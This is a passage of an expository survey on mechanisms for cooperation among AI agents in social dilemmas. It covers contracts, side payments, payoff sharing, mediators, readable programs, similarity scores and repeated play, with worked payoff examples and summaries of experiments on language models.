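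Contracts that transfer payoffs still require someone to establish who defected. Let p be the chance of catching a defector and q the chance of wrongly convicting a cooperator, as for fines, and let a convicted agent pay T to its partner. Like a fine of the same size, the transfer deters defection when (p − q)T is at least 1. But wrongful transfers cancel out over many trades, because an honest agent pays qT on average for wrong verdicts against it and receives qT for wrong verdicts against its partner. With p = 0.5 and q = 0.3, T must be at least 5. At T = 5, on average, wrongful fines would cost an honest agent 1.5 per trade, while wrongful transfers would cost it nothing. However, the accuser collects the transfer, so an agent can earn more by getting its partner wrongly convicted than from the trade itself.

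### Proposal, veto and enforcement

*Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) turned this idea into a general procedure for Markov games, in which agents act repeatedly and their actions change a shared situation, such as the level of pollution in a river. A contract fixes how much each agent pays or receives for every situation and every combination of actions. The payments must sum to zero, so a contract only transfers payoff between agents.

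Before play starts, one agent proposes a contract to transfer payoffs between agents, and any other agent can veto it. After a veto, the agents play the original game. If no agent vetoes the contract, the transfers become automatic and no agent can back out later.

Christoffersen and colleagues prove that every subgame-perfect equilibrium of the extended game maximises welfare. This is stronger than showing that a good equilibrium exists, because it rules out the bad equilibria that many cooperation mechanisms leave in place when they add a good one.

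The proof works backwards from the veto. Suppose the travel agent proposes a contract. If the data agent vetoes it, both defect and the data agent gets 1, so the data agent accepts any contract that leaves it with more than 1. The travel agent can therefore propose the 1.5 transfer plus a fixed fee of 0.99 from the data agent. The data agent pays this fee regardless of what either agent does, so cooperation is still dominant. Both cooperate, and the travel agent ends with 2.99 and the data agent with 1.01.

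Now suppose there were an equilibrium with a welfare of only 3. The data agent gets at least 1 in it, because it can always veto, so the travel agent gets at most 2. But the travel agent could propose the contract with the fee instead and get 2.99, so the supposed equilibrium isn't one. The same argument rules out any welfare below 4, with a fee close enough to 1. In general, if W is the highest possible welfare and vⱼ is what agent j gets after a veto, the proposer can secure any amount below

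W − (sum of vⱼ over all the other agents).

The other agents never accept less than their vⱼ, and the total payoff can't exceed W. In equilibrium, the proposer therefore gets exactly W minus the sum of the others' vⱼ, and welfare is W.

Each step of this argument rests on an assumption. The permitted contracts must make it possible to punish any deviation in any situation; if the platform capped transfers at 0.5, the agents in the running example would still defect. The agents and the enforcer must be able to observe the conduct that the contract responds to, and the enforcer must be able to collect from an agent that would rather not pay. Only one agent can be allowed to propose contracts; Christoffersen and colleagues give an example in which the theorem fails when several can.

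The journal version, *Formal contracts mitigate social dilemmas in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Haupt, Christoffersen and colleagues, 2024), shows that a richer set of contracts leads to higher welfare even when agents see only part of the situation. This guarantee is weaker because welfare may still fall short of the highest possible, and no set of contracts covers effort that only the agent itself can see.

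The theorem also does not guarantee a fair split. The proposer takes the whole surplus, which is everything that cooperation adds to what the agents would have had without a contract. In the running example the split approaches 3 to 1, but welfare is the sum of the payoffs, so it is the same as if each agent had 2. Owners would still care about the split, because proposing is worth 2 units more per trade than responding, and agents would compete to go first. A platform could pick the proposer at random, which gives each agent 2 on average, or permit only contracts that treat both agents alike, which rules out the fee.

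### Contracts among agents that learn by trial and error

An equilibrium helps agents only if they can find it, so Christoffersen and colleagues trained agents by reinforcement learning, in which agents learn by trial and error to earn more reward. They used five games and groups of two, four and eight agents, with five training runs. Some games took a single move, while others simulated traffic, pollution and the use of a common resource. Agents that could sign contracts learned behaviour that raised the group's welfare, while selfish agents without contracts tended to get stuck in the dilemma. Five runs are too few to draw firm conclusions from small differences between methods.

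These agents learned from scratch by playing one game many times. Language models already have a general ability to read and weigh contracts, so how they propose and accept them has to be tested separately. The older experiments still help show why it is hard to search for a good contract. An agent can tell whether a contract is good only after it and its partners have learned to play under it, and a rich set of contracts contains many to try. Richer contracts therefore raise the welfare that agents could reach but make it harder for them to learn to reach it.

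Haupt and colleagues made the search easier by borrowing a method from multi-objective reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns to act well under many goals instead of one. The method applies here because each contract changes what an agent earns for each action, which in effect gives the agent a different goal.

The more recent *Algorithmic Contract Design with Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Molina Concha, Park and colleagues, 2026) gives the search for a contract to an outside principal, the party that commissions the work. The principal chooses which agents to recruit and what incentives to offer them, and evaluates each design by training agents under it. Because each evaluation takes a lot of computation, the search program tests the designs likely to be most informative. In social dilemma environments, it found workable contracts efficiently and improved the group's results.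 This method suits a platform owner or a large buyer better than two strangers who interact only once.

### When every agent can make promises at once

Two separate promises can produce the same payoffs as the joint contract in the first table. If each agent promises to pay the other 1.5 for cooperating, the payments cancel when both cooperate, and a lone defector pays 1.5 to its partner. Unlike with a joint contract, neither agent needs the other's consent, so each can choose its promise by considering only its own payoff.

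Suppose the data agent has promised 1.5 and the travel agent then promises just 1.01. The data agent still cooperates, because cooperating earns it 2 − 1.5 + 1.01 = 1.51 and defecting earns it 3 − 1.5 = 1.5. The travel agent ends with 2.49. This undercutting shifts money between the agents without ending cooperation, as long as neither promise drops below 1. In other games, promises cause real harm.

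In *Endogenous games and mechanisms*, Jackson and Wilkie (2005) studied games in which players can simultaneously make binding promises to pay each other any amount before they play. They showed that rational players don't always use these promises to reach the best outcome, even when promises are free to make and everyone knows all the payoffs. Their examples include public goods, shared resources and competing firms.

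*Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments* (Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) uses a lopsided version of Chicken to show the problem. In Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or go straight. Player 1's payoff is listed first.

| Original game | Player 2 swerves | Player 2 goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 swerves** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |
| **Player 1 goes straight** | 2, 0 | −10, −10 |

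Welfare is highest, at 3, when player 1 swerves and player 2 goes straight. Player 1 prefers the reverse, which gives it 2 instead of 1. So it promises to pay 20 units to player 2 if player 1 swerves and player 2 goes straight.

| After the promise | Player 2 swerves | Player 2 goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 swerves** | 0, 0 | −19, 22 |
| **Player 1 goes straight** | 2, 0 | −10, −10 |

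Player 1 now does better by going straight in either column, since it would lose less in a crash than by making the promised payment. Player 2 can see this and swerves, so player 1 never transfers the 20 units. Player 1 gets 2, player 2 gets nothing, and welfare falls from 3 to 2.

Player 1 promises a payment that it never has to make, as the outsider does in Monderer and Tennenholtz's server example. But player 1 uses the promise against player 2, by making it too expensive for itself to back down. Player 2 would have vetoed the promise if it could. When every player can make such promises, some games that had an efficient equilibrium without side payments have only inefficient ones with them.

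*Alternate contracts for side payments* analyses two-player games in which the players take turns making binding offers, and finds that the equilibria are more efficient, by one measure, than when both players make offers simultaneously.

### Small promises over several rounds

One fix is to let any player cancel all the promises before the game begins. In Chicken, Player 2 would cancel the promise to pay 20. Geffner and colleagues show that this would work but consider it unrealistic, because players would need the power to annul each other's binding commitments. They get nearly the same results by limiting how much a player can promise at a time.

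In each round, every player may pledge extra payments for any outcomes it chooses, up to a fixed cap on each outcome. It can pledge to pay the money to another player or to destroy it. The pledges are public and bind at once. The players then hold another round if they all vote for one. Otherwise they play the game with all the pledges made so far.

In Chicken with a cap of 1, player 1 would need 12 rounds to make swerving worse for itself than crashing, because its payoff from swerving has to fall from 1 to below −10. However, player 2 can end the process after the first round.

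The protocol also lets players build up to an outcome that a single round of promises would spoil. Geffner and colleagues use this game:

| | Player 2 plays A | Player 2 plays B |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 plays A** | 0, 0 | −2, −2 |
| **Player 1 plays B** | −2, −2 | 10, −3 |

If both play B, welfare is 7, but player 2 loses 3. A is dominant for player 2, and without payments both play A and get 0. Player 1 would gain more than enough from both playing B to compensate player 2, but in a single round with no cap, it has no reason to pay more than the minimum. If player 1 plays B, player 2 gets −2 from playing A, so a payment of 1 makes B just as good. Player 2 then ends with −2, which is worse than the 0 it gets without payments.

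With a cap of 1, the players can instead follow a plan in which player 1 pledges, in each of six rounds, to pay player 2 1 more unit if both play B.

| Rounds completed | Player 1's payoff if both play B | Player 2's payoff if both play B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | −3 |
| 1 | 9 | −2 |
| 2 | 8 | −1 |
| 3 | 7 | 0 |
| 4 | 6 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 2 |
| 6 | 4 | 3 |

After the sixth round they stop and both play B. If either departs from the plan earlier, they stop immediately and both play A.

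Player 1 would rather stop after the first round and collect 9. But if it does, player 2 plays A, and player 1's best reply is also A, so it gets 0 instead of 4. The threat is credible because mutual A is an equilibrium, and a player that switches away from A alone drops from 0 to −2. A surprise pledge can't break that equilibrium, since a pledge of at most 1 can't overcome a gap of 2. Geffner and colleagues call such a fallback a punishment equilibrium. Each player must prefer the target to it, and no single round of pledges can be enough to break it. Geffner and colleagues compare the process to disarmament talks, in which each side gives up a few weapons at a time so that neither is exposed to a surprise attack.

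The same approach works in the running example without payments between the agents. With a cap of 0.25, each agent pledges in every round to destroy another 0.25 of its own payoff if it defects on a cooperator. After four rounds, defecting on a cooperator yields 2, the same as cooperating, and after five it yields 1.75. Mutual defection remains an equilibrium and serves as the punishment for an agent that stops pledging. The result is weaker than with the 1.5 transfer, which makes cooperation dominant, because mutual defection is still an equilibrium after the pledging ends.

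Geffner and colleagues prove that destroying money is enough whenever some outcome is strictly better for every player than the equilibrium they start from. It isn't enough in the game with A and B, because player 2 has to be better off and only a payment can achieve that. Their main theorem covers such cases. It applies to any finite game with an equilibrium that meets a technical condition. For any division of the highest possible welfare that gives every player strictly more than that equilibrium does, there is a small enough cap for which the protocol has a subgame-perfect equilibrium with exactly that division.

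The condition is that the equilibrium is non-degenerate. Roughly, this means that no agent is close to switching to an action it doesn't already use, and that small changes to the payoffs shift the equilibrium only slightly. Most equilibria meet this condition. The following game shows what can go wrong with one that doesn't.

| | Player 2 plays A | Player 2 plays B | Player 2 plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
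| **Player 1 plays A** | 5, 5 | 0, 5 | 0, 0 |
| **Player 1 plays B** | 5, 0 | 9, 2 | 7, 1 |
| **Player 1 plays C** | 0, 0 | 1, 7 | 6, 6 |

Mutual A pays each player 5, but it is only a weak equilibrium because a player who switches to B also gets 5. The players would like to reach mutual C, where welfare is 12. But player 1 can pledge a tiny amount in the first round, making B dominant for at least one player, and then vote to stop. Mutual B is then the only equilibrium, and it pays 9 to player 1 and 2 to player 2, who would have been better off without the protocol. If mutual A paid each player 5.5 instead, the players could still credibly threaten to return to it, and a cap below 0.25 would be enough to reach mutual C.

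The size of the cap is a practical difficulty because a smaller cap requires more rounds. The number of rounds also grows with the number of players, the number of actions and the size of the payoffs. Geffner and colleagues prove that a safe cap exists but don't give a useful formula for it, and a cap calculated from their proof would probably be far smaller than necessary. They also assume that all players know each other's payoffs. Agents that belong to competing firms will usually have private information, and whether the result holds in that case is an open question.

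Even when all these conditions hold, the theorem only establishes that the agents can reach an outcome, and they may not reach it. They have to find a fairly intricate plan and agree on one of many possible divisions of the surplus, when each would like a larger share. Geffner and colleagues answer that their proofs spell out the plan, and that a platform could set a default division, such as equal shares, for when the agents can't agree. New inefficient equilibria may also appear, but they can't be much worse than the original ones, because any player can stop after the first small pledges.

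The agents may still never start. Geffner and colleagues cite evidence that people tend to avoid inefficient outcomes when their interests are aligned, and theories of why rational players would, but neither guarantees that the agents will. The single-proposer protocol has a stronger theorem, because all of its equilibria are efficient, but it gives the proposer the whole surplus. Staged pledges can support an even split, but the agents or the platform must settle on one.

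### Sharing payoffs instead of judging conduct

A contract that lists forbidden actions becomes long when there are many actions and situations. Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) propose a much shorter one, in which agents agree before the game to give one another a fixed share of whatever they earn. Each agent then bears part of any loss it causes its partner. If the share is large enough, cooperation becomes the dominant strategy.

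Suppose each of n agents keeps a share s of its own payoff and divides the rest equally among the others. Agent i then ends with

s × (its own payoff) + (1 − s) ÷ (n − 1) × (sum of the others' payoffs).

In the running example, there is one other agent. Against a cooperator, cooperating yields 2s + 2(1 − s) = 2 and defecting yields 3s, so cooperation is at least as good if s is no more than 2/3. Against a defector, cooperating yields 3(1 − s) and defecting yields 1, which gives the same limit. The agents must keep no more than two thirds of their own payoffs. At exactly two thirds they are indifferent, so they need to give away slightly more than a third. If each keeps 60 percent, the payoffs are:

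| | Data agent cooperates | Data agent defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Travel agent cooperates** | 2, 2 | 1.2, 1.8 |
| **Travel agent defects** | 1.8, 1.2 | 1, 1 |

Willis and colleagues call the limiting share the symmetrical self-interest level. It doubles as a measure of how severe a dilemma is, since agents that can keep most of their payoffs need little persuading. If an agent gains g by defecting and the others together lose L, whatever anyone else does, the limit is

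L ÷ [L + (n − 1) × g].

In the running example, g is 1 and L is 2, so the limit is 2/3. In Willis and colleagues' version of the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation is worth 3 to the partner instead of 2, which raises the limit to 3/4.

Agents in larger groups usually have to share more of their payoffs. In the three-agent public goods game from *CoopEval*, an agent that withholds its unit gains 0.5 and costs the others 1 in total, so each agent can keep half of its payoff. In Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' seven-agent game, leaving aside its rewards and punishments, each agent can keep only 23 percent. No agent ever has to keep less than 1/n, because at that share every agent receives an equal part of the total and so wants the total to be as large as possible. If all contribute equally, sharing leaves no agent worse off, since each receives as much from the others as it hands over.

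Agents can often keep more of their payoffs if they pay only those whose conduct affects them. Willis and colleagues compare two dilemmas with three agents, in which cooperating costs an agent 1 and produces a benefit of 3. In the first, the benefit is split between the other two agents, and each agent can keep at most 3/5 of its payoff without making defection profitable. In the second, the agents form a ring and each one's cooperation benefits only the next. The limit is still 3/5 if each agent shares equally with all the others, but it rises to 3/4, the same as with two agents, if each pays only the neighbour whose work it depends on. Willis and colleagues call the highest limit under any arrangement of payments the general self-interest level, and find it with a linear program, a standard method for optimising under linear constraints. For a chain of AI agents that buy services from one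 another, this suggests that each should share its earnings with its direct suppliers rather than with the whole chain.

When agents share payoffs, nobody has to decide who defected, but somebody has to know what each agent earned, in a currency that all of them value equally. Earnings may be easier to observe than conduct, but what can be observed is often incomplete. If the agents share only revenue, because nobody can verify the cost of careful work, an agent in the running example bears the full cost of 1 and receives a share of the 2 units it creates for its partner. It then cooperates only if it receives at least half of those units, so the limit on the share each agent can keep falls from two thirds to one half. An agent that can hide revenue also has a reason to do so, because it keeps all of what it hides.

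Every contract also needs a way to enforce payment when an agent no longer wants to pay. Willis and colleagues mention courts and smart contracts (blockchain programs that transfer money automatically when set conditions are met). A smart contract can enforce payment without a judge if the agents have deposited the money in advance, but it still depends on accurate information about what happened. Alternatively, each agent can submit a program that acts on its behalf and that the other programs can inspect before the game begins. The agents can then verify how a partner will behave instead of arranging to be paid if it misbehaves.

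## Mediators and commitments that other agents can read

Agents that can't collect money from each other can still make cooperation pay if each one's choice depends on the other's. One way is to hand both choices to a mediator, which in the running example cooperates for both agents if both delegate and defects for one that delegates alone. Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz, in *Group Dominant Strategies*, work out the enlarged payoff table for a prisoner's dilemma with slightly different numbers. With the running example's payoffs, the table is:

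| | Data agent cooperates | Data agent defects | Data agent delegates |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Travel agent cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 0, 3 |
| **Travel agent defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| **Travel agent delegates** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |

If the data agent cooperates directly, the travel agent gets 3 whether it defects or delegates. If the data agent defects, the travel agent gets 1 either way. If the data agent delegates, the travel agent gets 1 by defecting and 2 by delegating. Delegating is therefore never worse for the travel agent than defecting, and it is better when the data agent also delegates. Delegating is also better than cooperating directly, whatever the data agent does.

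Mutual defection is still a Nash equilibrium, because an agent whose partner defects gains nothing by delegating. But the agent loses nothing either, so it should delegate if there is even a small chance that its partner will.

The mediator's plan has to be conditional. If it always cooperated on behalf of agents that delegated, delegating would be equivalent to cooperating, and agents would do better by defecting. In *Mediated Equilibria in Load-Balancing Games*, Davis, Liben-Nowell and colleagues describe mediators as more powerful than an adviser that can only recommend actions, but less powerful than an authority that can dictate them.

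The mediator only has to track who delegated, whereas a fine or a contract requires a verdict on someone's conduct. The mediator must also be able to carry out the delegated action. A navigation service can choose a driver's route, and a marketplace that hosts the data firm's model could run the careful version itself, but a marketplace that only passes messages between the two firms couldn't.

### Groups that leave together

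A Nash equilibrium only rules out gains by one agent acting alone, but agents with the same owner could easily leave a mediator together. *Strong mediated equilibrium* (Monderer and Tennenholtz, 2009) studies plans that withstand such joint departures. It builds on Robert Aumann's 1959 concept of strong equilibrium, in which no group of any size can change its actions together so that every member gains. A strong mediated equilibrium is a mediator's plan under which delegation by every agent meets that standard.

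Mutual defection in the original prisoner's dilemma doesn't meet this requirement, even though defection is dominant, because both agents gain if they switch to cooperation together. Mutual delegation meets it because no outcome gives both agents a payoff above 2.

With more agents, a plan can stop every individual and still fail against a pair. Take the seven-agent public goods game from *Corrupted by Reasoning*, without its rewards and punishments, where each agent's 20 tokens become 32 if all contribute everything. Suppose the mediator contributes for everyone if all seven delegate and contributes nothing if one stays out, but keeps contributing for the other five if two stay out. An agent that leaves alone drops from 32 to 20. Two that leave together and contribute nothing each get

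20 + 1.6 × 100 ÷ 7 = 42.9.

A mediator that contributes nothing unless all seven agents delegate solves this problem. Even if six agents left together and contributed everything, they would get only 27.4 each. But under this stricter plan, a single offline or faulty agent ends cooperation for the other six.

Few games have a strong equilibrium without a mediator. As Davis and colleagues report, Monderer and Tennenholtz proved that a mediator can reach the highest possible welfare in any symmetric game, with a plan that no group of agents can gain by leaving. In a symmetric game, all agents have the same options and payoffs don't depend on the agents' identities. If the best outcome requires one agent to do worse than the rest, the mediator picks that agent at random.

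Davis and colleagues illustrate this with jobs that choose between two machines. The slow machine delays any job by slightly more than 1. The fast machine causes no delay unless every job uses it, in which case each waits 1. Each job does better on the fast machine whatever the others do, so they all choose it and wait 1. A mediator can send one randomly chosen job to the slow machine and the rest to the fast one. With ten jobs, this cuts each job's expected wait to just over 0.1. If any job refuses to delegate its choice, the mediator sends all the others to the fast machine, and the one that refused waits at least 1.

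The guarantee weakens when the jobs differ in size. With two jobs, two machines and delays proportional to load, the best mediated equilibrium can be about 21 percent worse than the optimum. With arbitrary delays, the worst-case guarantee with a mediator is no better than that of the best Nash equilibrium without one. This matters for AI agents because a travel company and a data firm seldom have interchangeable roles.

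Mediators can work even when agents have unequal roles. In the trust game, a mediator can invest and split the proceeds if both sides delegate to it. If only the investor delegates, the mediator doesn't invest, and if only the partner delegates, it keeps the proceeds for the partner. When the other side delegates, each side then gets 10 by delegating too and at most 4 by not delegating.

### From hand-written plans to agent markets

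These mediators follow plans written for one particular game. *Improving Social Welfare While Preserving Autonomy via a Pareto Mediator* (2021) offers a general method. Each agent submits an action and says whether the mediator may change it. The mediator then chooses the actions that maximize the delegating agents' total payoff without leaving any of them worse off than under the actions they submitted. If both agents in the running example submit "defect" and delegate, the mediator replaces both actions with cooperation. If one submits "cooperate" and the other submits "defect", the mediator changes nothing, because the defector already gets 3. Submitting "defect" is therefore safe, and mutual cooperation becomes a strong equilibrium. Researchers have since used reinforcement learning to train mediators that act for the agents that commit to them.

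In *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, a position paper first circulated in December 2025, Madmon and Tennenholtz argue that mediation should start earlier, when owners choose which agents to deploy. They use "mediator" broadly, for anyone who restricts which agents owners can choose, pays for or recommends certain choices, or controls what owners know.

In one example, two owners deploy bargaining agents. Each can use a strong model or a cheap one, and the second owner can also give its agent a tool that looks up market prices and improves its bargaining position. In the only equilibrium, both use cheap models, the second owner uses the tool, and each gets a payoff of 3.90. Both would do better with strong models and no tool, which would give the first owner 3.91 and the second 4.23. If the platform bans the tool, both still choose cheap models, but the payoffs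 become 4.62 and 3.85. Total welfare rises from 7.80 to 8.47, but the second owner loses slightly and so would never have agreed to the ban. With a mediator, an agent can always decline to delegate.

Madmon and Tennenholtz also apply the idea to recorded bargaining results for 13 language models. They treat the average payoffs for each pair of models as a game between two owners and calculate the outcomes under different rules. Limiting both owners to Google's Gemini models, excluding one outdated version, raises welfare by about 11 percent. Allowing the outdated version creates a second equilibrium where welfare is lower than with no restriction. Recommending pairs of models, and giving owners vouchers when both follow the recommendation, raises welfare by about 30 percent. The vouchers cost roughly a third of that gain.

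No owner faced these rules, and the models are old. But the calculation shows how much a platform would need to know to intervene well, because adding one model to the list turns an improvement into a possible loss.

### Who runs the mediator, what it sees and how it fails

One objection to mediation is that markets correct themselves and outside intervention would stifle experiments. Madmon and Tennenholtz concede that many interactions need no mediator and call for methods to identify those that do. Another objection is that mediation can take from some to give to others. They suggest that a mediator could accept only changes that leave nobody worse off, though this condition would rule out their own tool ban. They would also count outsiders who lose from a rule, such as the makers of excluded models, as players in the game.

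Those replies leave open who should run the mediator. The platform where agents meet is the obvious candidate, since it already controls which models and tools they can use. But a platform that sells models has a reason to limit customers to its own products, whether or not this helps them.

The mediator may also need a lot of information. In the prisoner's dilemma, it only needs to know which agents delegated to it. Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz look for plans under which no group of agents can do better by leaving, whatever the others do, and find that the prisoner's dilemma is in a sense the only game where this information is enough. In other games, the mediator has to observe the actions of the agents that did not delegate before it acts for those that did. In a market, it would have to read competitors' orders before placing its clients' orders.

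If the mediator breaks down and defects for both agents, they get 1 each, the same as without it. It does more harm if it sometimes mistakes an agent that delegated alone for one of a pair and cooperates for it. If this happens with probability r, a defector facing a delegating partner gets 1 + 2r on average. Mutual delegation remains an equilibrium if r is at most one half, but delegating is no longer safe, because a delegating agent whose partner defects now gets 1 − r on average instead of 1. A mediator that cannot tell whether both agents delegated should therefore defect.

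A captured mediator is worse. The data firm could bribe it to cooperate for the travel agent and defect for the data agent when both delegate. This would give the data firm 3 instead of 2, so it would pay up to 1 per trade. The risk is plausible for mediators built on language models, since the leaders in Baltaji and Varshney's public goods games went easier on members that offered them money. If the travel agent expects such a betrayal with probability c, it gets 2(1 − c) by delegating and 1 by defecting, so it should keep delegating as long as c is below one half. The right to leave is therefore weak protection on its own, and the agents also need a way to check that the mediator followed its published plan.

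### Programs that read each other

A short program can do the mediator's job without giving anyone discretion, provided that each player's program can read the other's source code before it plays. Tennenholtz proposed this in 2004. In a program equilibrium, no player gains by replacing its own program while the other's stays the same. The simplest example for the running example has two lines:

```
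if other_program == this_program: cooperate
else: defect
```

If both agents submit this program, both cooperate and get 2. If the data agent switches to any other program, the travel agent's program defects, and the data agent gets at most 1. As in the table for delegation, the program earns 3 against one that always cooperates, 1 against one that always defects and 2 against its own copy.

The program is fragile because it compares text rather than behaviour. An extra space or a renamed variable makes two programs with the same logic defect on each other. Owners who write their own code will almost never produce identical text by chance, so they must agree on the text beforehand and update it at the same time. Programs that examine behaviour can cooperate despite such differences. Some cooperate only if they can prove a suitable statement about the other program's behaviour. Others simulate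 the other program, but two programs that each wait for a simulation of the other may never finish.

Language models offer a less exact alternative, since they can read unfamiliar code and judge what it will do. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested this on 239 human-written strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The models had to predict whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. OpenAI's o4-mini was right 88 percent of the time when the researchers hid the strategies' names, and 84 percent when they scrambled every name in the code. Strategies that involve chance were harder to classify. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025), developed in parallel, also uses language models as approximate interpreters of other agents' code.

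Suppose an agent in the running example cooperates whenever it classifies its partner's program as cooperative, and is right with probability a about both kinds of program. The partner gets 2a on average if it submits a program that always cooperates, and 3 − 2a if it submits one that always defects. The cooperative program is therefore the better choice if a is at least 75 percent. The best models in Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's test exceed that, but nobody had written those strategies to fool a reader, which an owner with money at stake could do.

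Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had copies of the model Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other. In each of ten stages, an agent saw its opponent's previous program and wrote a new one, which then played ten rounds. The researchers told some agents only to maximise their payoff, cooperative agents to do so without deceit or exploitation, and deceptive agents to deceive where it helped. The agents played a prisoner's dilemma and a game about collecting coins on a grid. In both games, agents generally earned most when their partner was cooperative. The other two types exploited the cooperative agents only moderately, and the deceptive agents did not earn much more than their opponents.

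These results are weaker evidence for program equilibrium than they look. The programs inspected their opponent's code much more in the first stage than afterwards. In the prisoner's dilemma, they became simpler over time and settled on variants of tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move. Ten rounds of play can sustain such reciprocity even if the programs can't read each other's code.

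The researchers then simulated populations in which higher-earning types become more common. In the coin game, agents that simply maximised their payoff took over from any starting mix. In the prisoner's dilemma, all-cooperative and all-deceptive populations were both stable, so the outcome depended on the starting mix.

Someone must also guarantee that the readable program an agent submits is the one that runs. A platform can do this by running both programs itself. The agents must then trust the platform as a third party, although it decides less than a mediator does and its work is easier to check.

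### Cooperating with an agent that decides alike

Agents may not want to reveal their code, and a partner could learn little from a large model's weights anyway. Oesterheld and colleagues showed in 2023 that agents can cooperate using only a single number that measures how much their policies differ. Each player submits a policy that chooses an action based on this number. For example, both policies might cooperate if the number is below some threshold. If the data agent switches to a policy that always defects, the number rises and the travel agent's policy defects too. Small differences don't prevent cooperation, unlike with the program that looks for its own copy.

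Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) tested a looser version of the 2023 proposal on language models in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*. Each agent receives a score for how similar its partner's decision-making is to its own before choosing an action. Unlike in the 2023 proposal, the score is fixed before play, so defecting doesn't change it.

Suppose an agent treats the score b as the probability that its partner will copy a change in its action. From mutual defection, switching to cooperation yields 2b on average, compared with 1 for staying put. From mutual cooperation, switching to defection yields b + 3(1 − b) = 3 − 2b, compared with 2. Cooperation is better in both cases if b is above 0.5. This threshold falls when cooperation is worth more, and is 0.2 if mutual cooperation yields 5 and defecting on a cooperator yields 6.

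This reasoning is controversial. It holds under evidential decision theory, which treats an agent's own choice as evidence of what a similar agent will choose. It fails under causal decision theory, because the choice doesn't influence the partner. An agent that follows causal decision theory will defect even at a score of 100 percent, since defecting still gains 1 whatever the partner does.

Kundu and colleagues gave nine models the running example's payoffs and told them to maximise their own points. Without a score, all but the old GPT-4o defected essentially every time. With one, six models never cooperated at a score of 0 percent, reached full cooperation somewhere between 60 and 80 percent, and always cooperated at 100 percent. Their written reasoning referred mostly to their own payoff and seldom to the group's, so the scores seem to have changed their calculations without making them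 more altruistic. A Gemini model set to reason at length switched sharply to cooperation at about 50 percent, as the formula predicts.

The effect was less reliable when conditions changed. In a three-player public goods game, where the formula also gives a threshold of 50 percent, only one of five models cooperated at high rates. Expressing the same score as a difference instead of a similarity made Claude Haiku 4.5 defect throughout and Gemma 4 cooperate only when told the difference was zero.

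The researchers also varied the claimed source of the score, which the prompts explained. The sources included seven existing tests, covering subjects from moral dilemmas to expert knowledge, and a test based on the same prisoner's dilemma. The controls were scores based on coin tosses and die rolls, which provide no information about either agent.

| | Score with no stated source | Score from random draws |
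|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | Cooperates more as the score rises | Much the same |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Cooperation peaks at 70% at a score of 80%, then falls to zero | Still cooperates at high scores |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Switches sharply to cooperation | Mostly defects, but cooperates about 25% of the time at a score of 100% |
| Gemma 4 31B | Switches sharply to cooperation | Mostly defects, but cooperates about 67% of the time at a score of 100% |
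| GPT 5.4 mini | Always defects | Always defects |

According to Tewolde's summary, cooperation changes little between meaningful and arbitrary scores. This is true of Gemini and Claude, for which arbitrary scores worked almost as well as meaningful ones, but DeepSeek and Gemma mostly distinguished between the two. None of the four models that responded to scores distinguished much between the meaningful sources, even though a test of the same game should be far more informative than a test of personality or everyday interests.

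Scores based on real answers have problems too. When Kundu and colleagues measured how often models agreed on difficult exam questions, the scores were low and the models earned an average of 1.02, barely more than under mutual defection. When each model instead judged its partner's similarity from the partner's answers and reasoning on the same exam, the average rose to 1.62. The models' ratings of their similarity were higher than the agreement scores, although the models were no more alike than before.

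A high similarity score can also leave a cooperative agent open to exploitation. GPT 5.4 mini never cooperated, yet its similarity to the other models was at least 62 percent on every measure except agreement on the exam. A partner that cooperated because of such a score got a payoff of 0, while GPT 5.4 mini got 3. An owner that could raise its agent's score without changing how the agent plays would profit in the same way.

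## Repeated dealings and reputation

Mediators, readable programs and similarity scores make one agent's choice depend on the other's within a single trade. Agents that trade many times can get the same effect from memory alone, because each can base its next choice on what the other has done. Nobody has to hold deposits or enforce a contract, but the agents must be likely enough to meet again.

### How likely the next round must be

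Suppose that after each trade, the travel agent and the data agent trade again with probability δ, the continuation probability. Both plan to retaliate permanently: they cooperate until either one defects, and then defect in every later round. An agent that always cooperates expects

2 + 2δ + 2δ² + … = 2 ÷ (1 − δ).

An agent that defects now gets 3 in this round and 1 in each later round, for a total of

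3 + δ + δ² + … = 3 + δ ÷ (1 − δ).

Cooperation is at least as good as defection when 2 ≥ 3(1 − δ) + δ, so δ must be at least one half. *CoopEval* (Tewolde et al.) uses δ = 0.8, which means the agents trade five times on average. Cooperating then yields 2 ÷ 0.2 = 10, while defecting once and being punished forever after yields 3 + 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 7.

If an agent gains g once by defecting and loses ℓ in each later round, δ must be at least g ÷ (g + ℓ) to make defection unprofitable. In the traveler's dilemma, an agent that undercuts a price of 5 gains 1 and then loses 3 a round, so δ must be at least one quarter. In the trust game, the partner gains 10 by keeping the proceeds and then loses 6 a round, so δ must be at least five eighths.

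The threat is credible because, once both agents expect defection, neither gains by cooperating alone instead of carrying out the punishment. Tewolde and colleagues prove that the same approach can sustain any outcome that every agent strictly prefers to an equilibrium of the one-round game, if δ is high enough. That includes outcomes that hurt outsiders, such as a cartel's prices.

Permanent defection also remains an equilibrium, whatever the value of δ. If the data agent will defect in every round no matter what the travel agent does, the travel agent loses 1 each time it cooperates and gains nothing later. Repetition therefore makes cooperation possible without ruling out permanent defection, and the agents still need some reason to start by cooperating.

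Repetition stops deterring defection if the agents know which round is the last. If both know that round ten is the last, a defection in that round can't be punished later, so both defect. Their behaviour in round nine then can't affect round ten, so they defect in round nine too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. A platform that relies on repetition should therefore avoid fixed end dates, or at least make renewal likely.

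### Retaliation when agents misread each other

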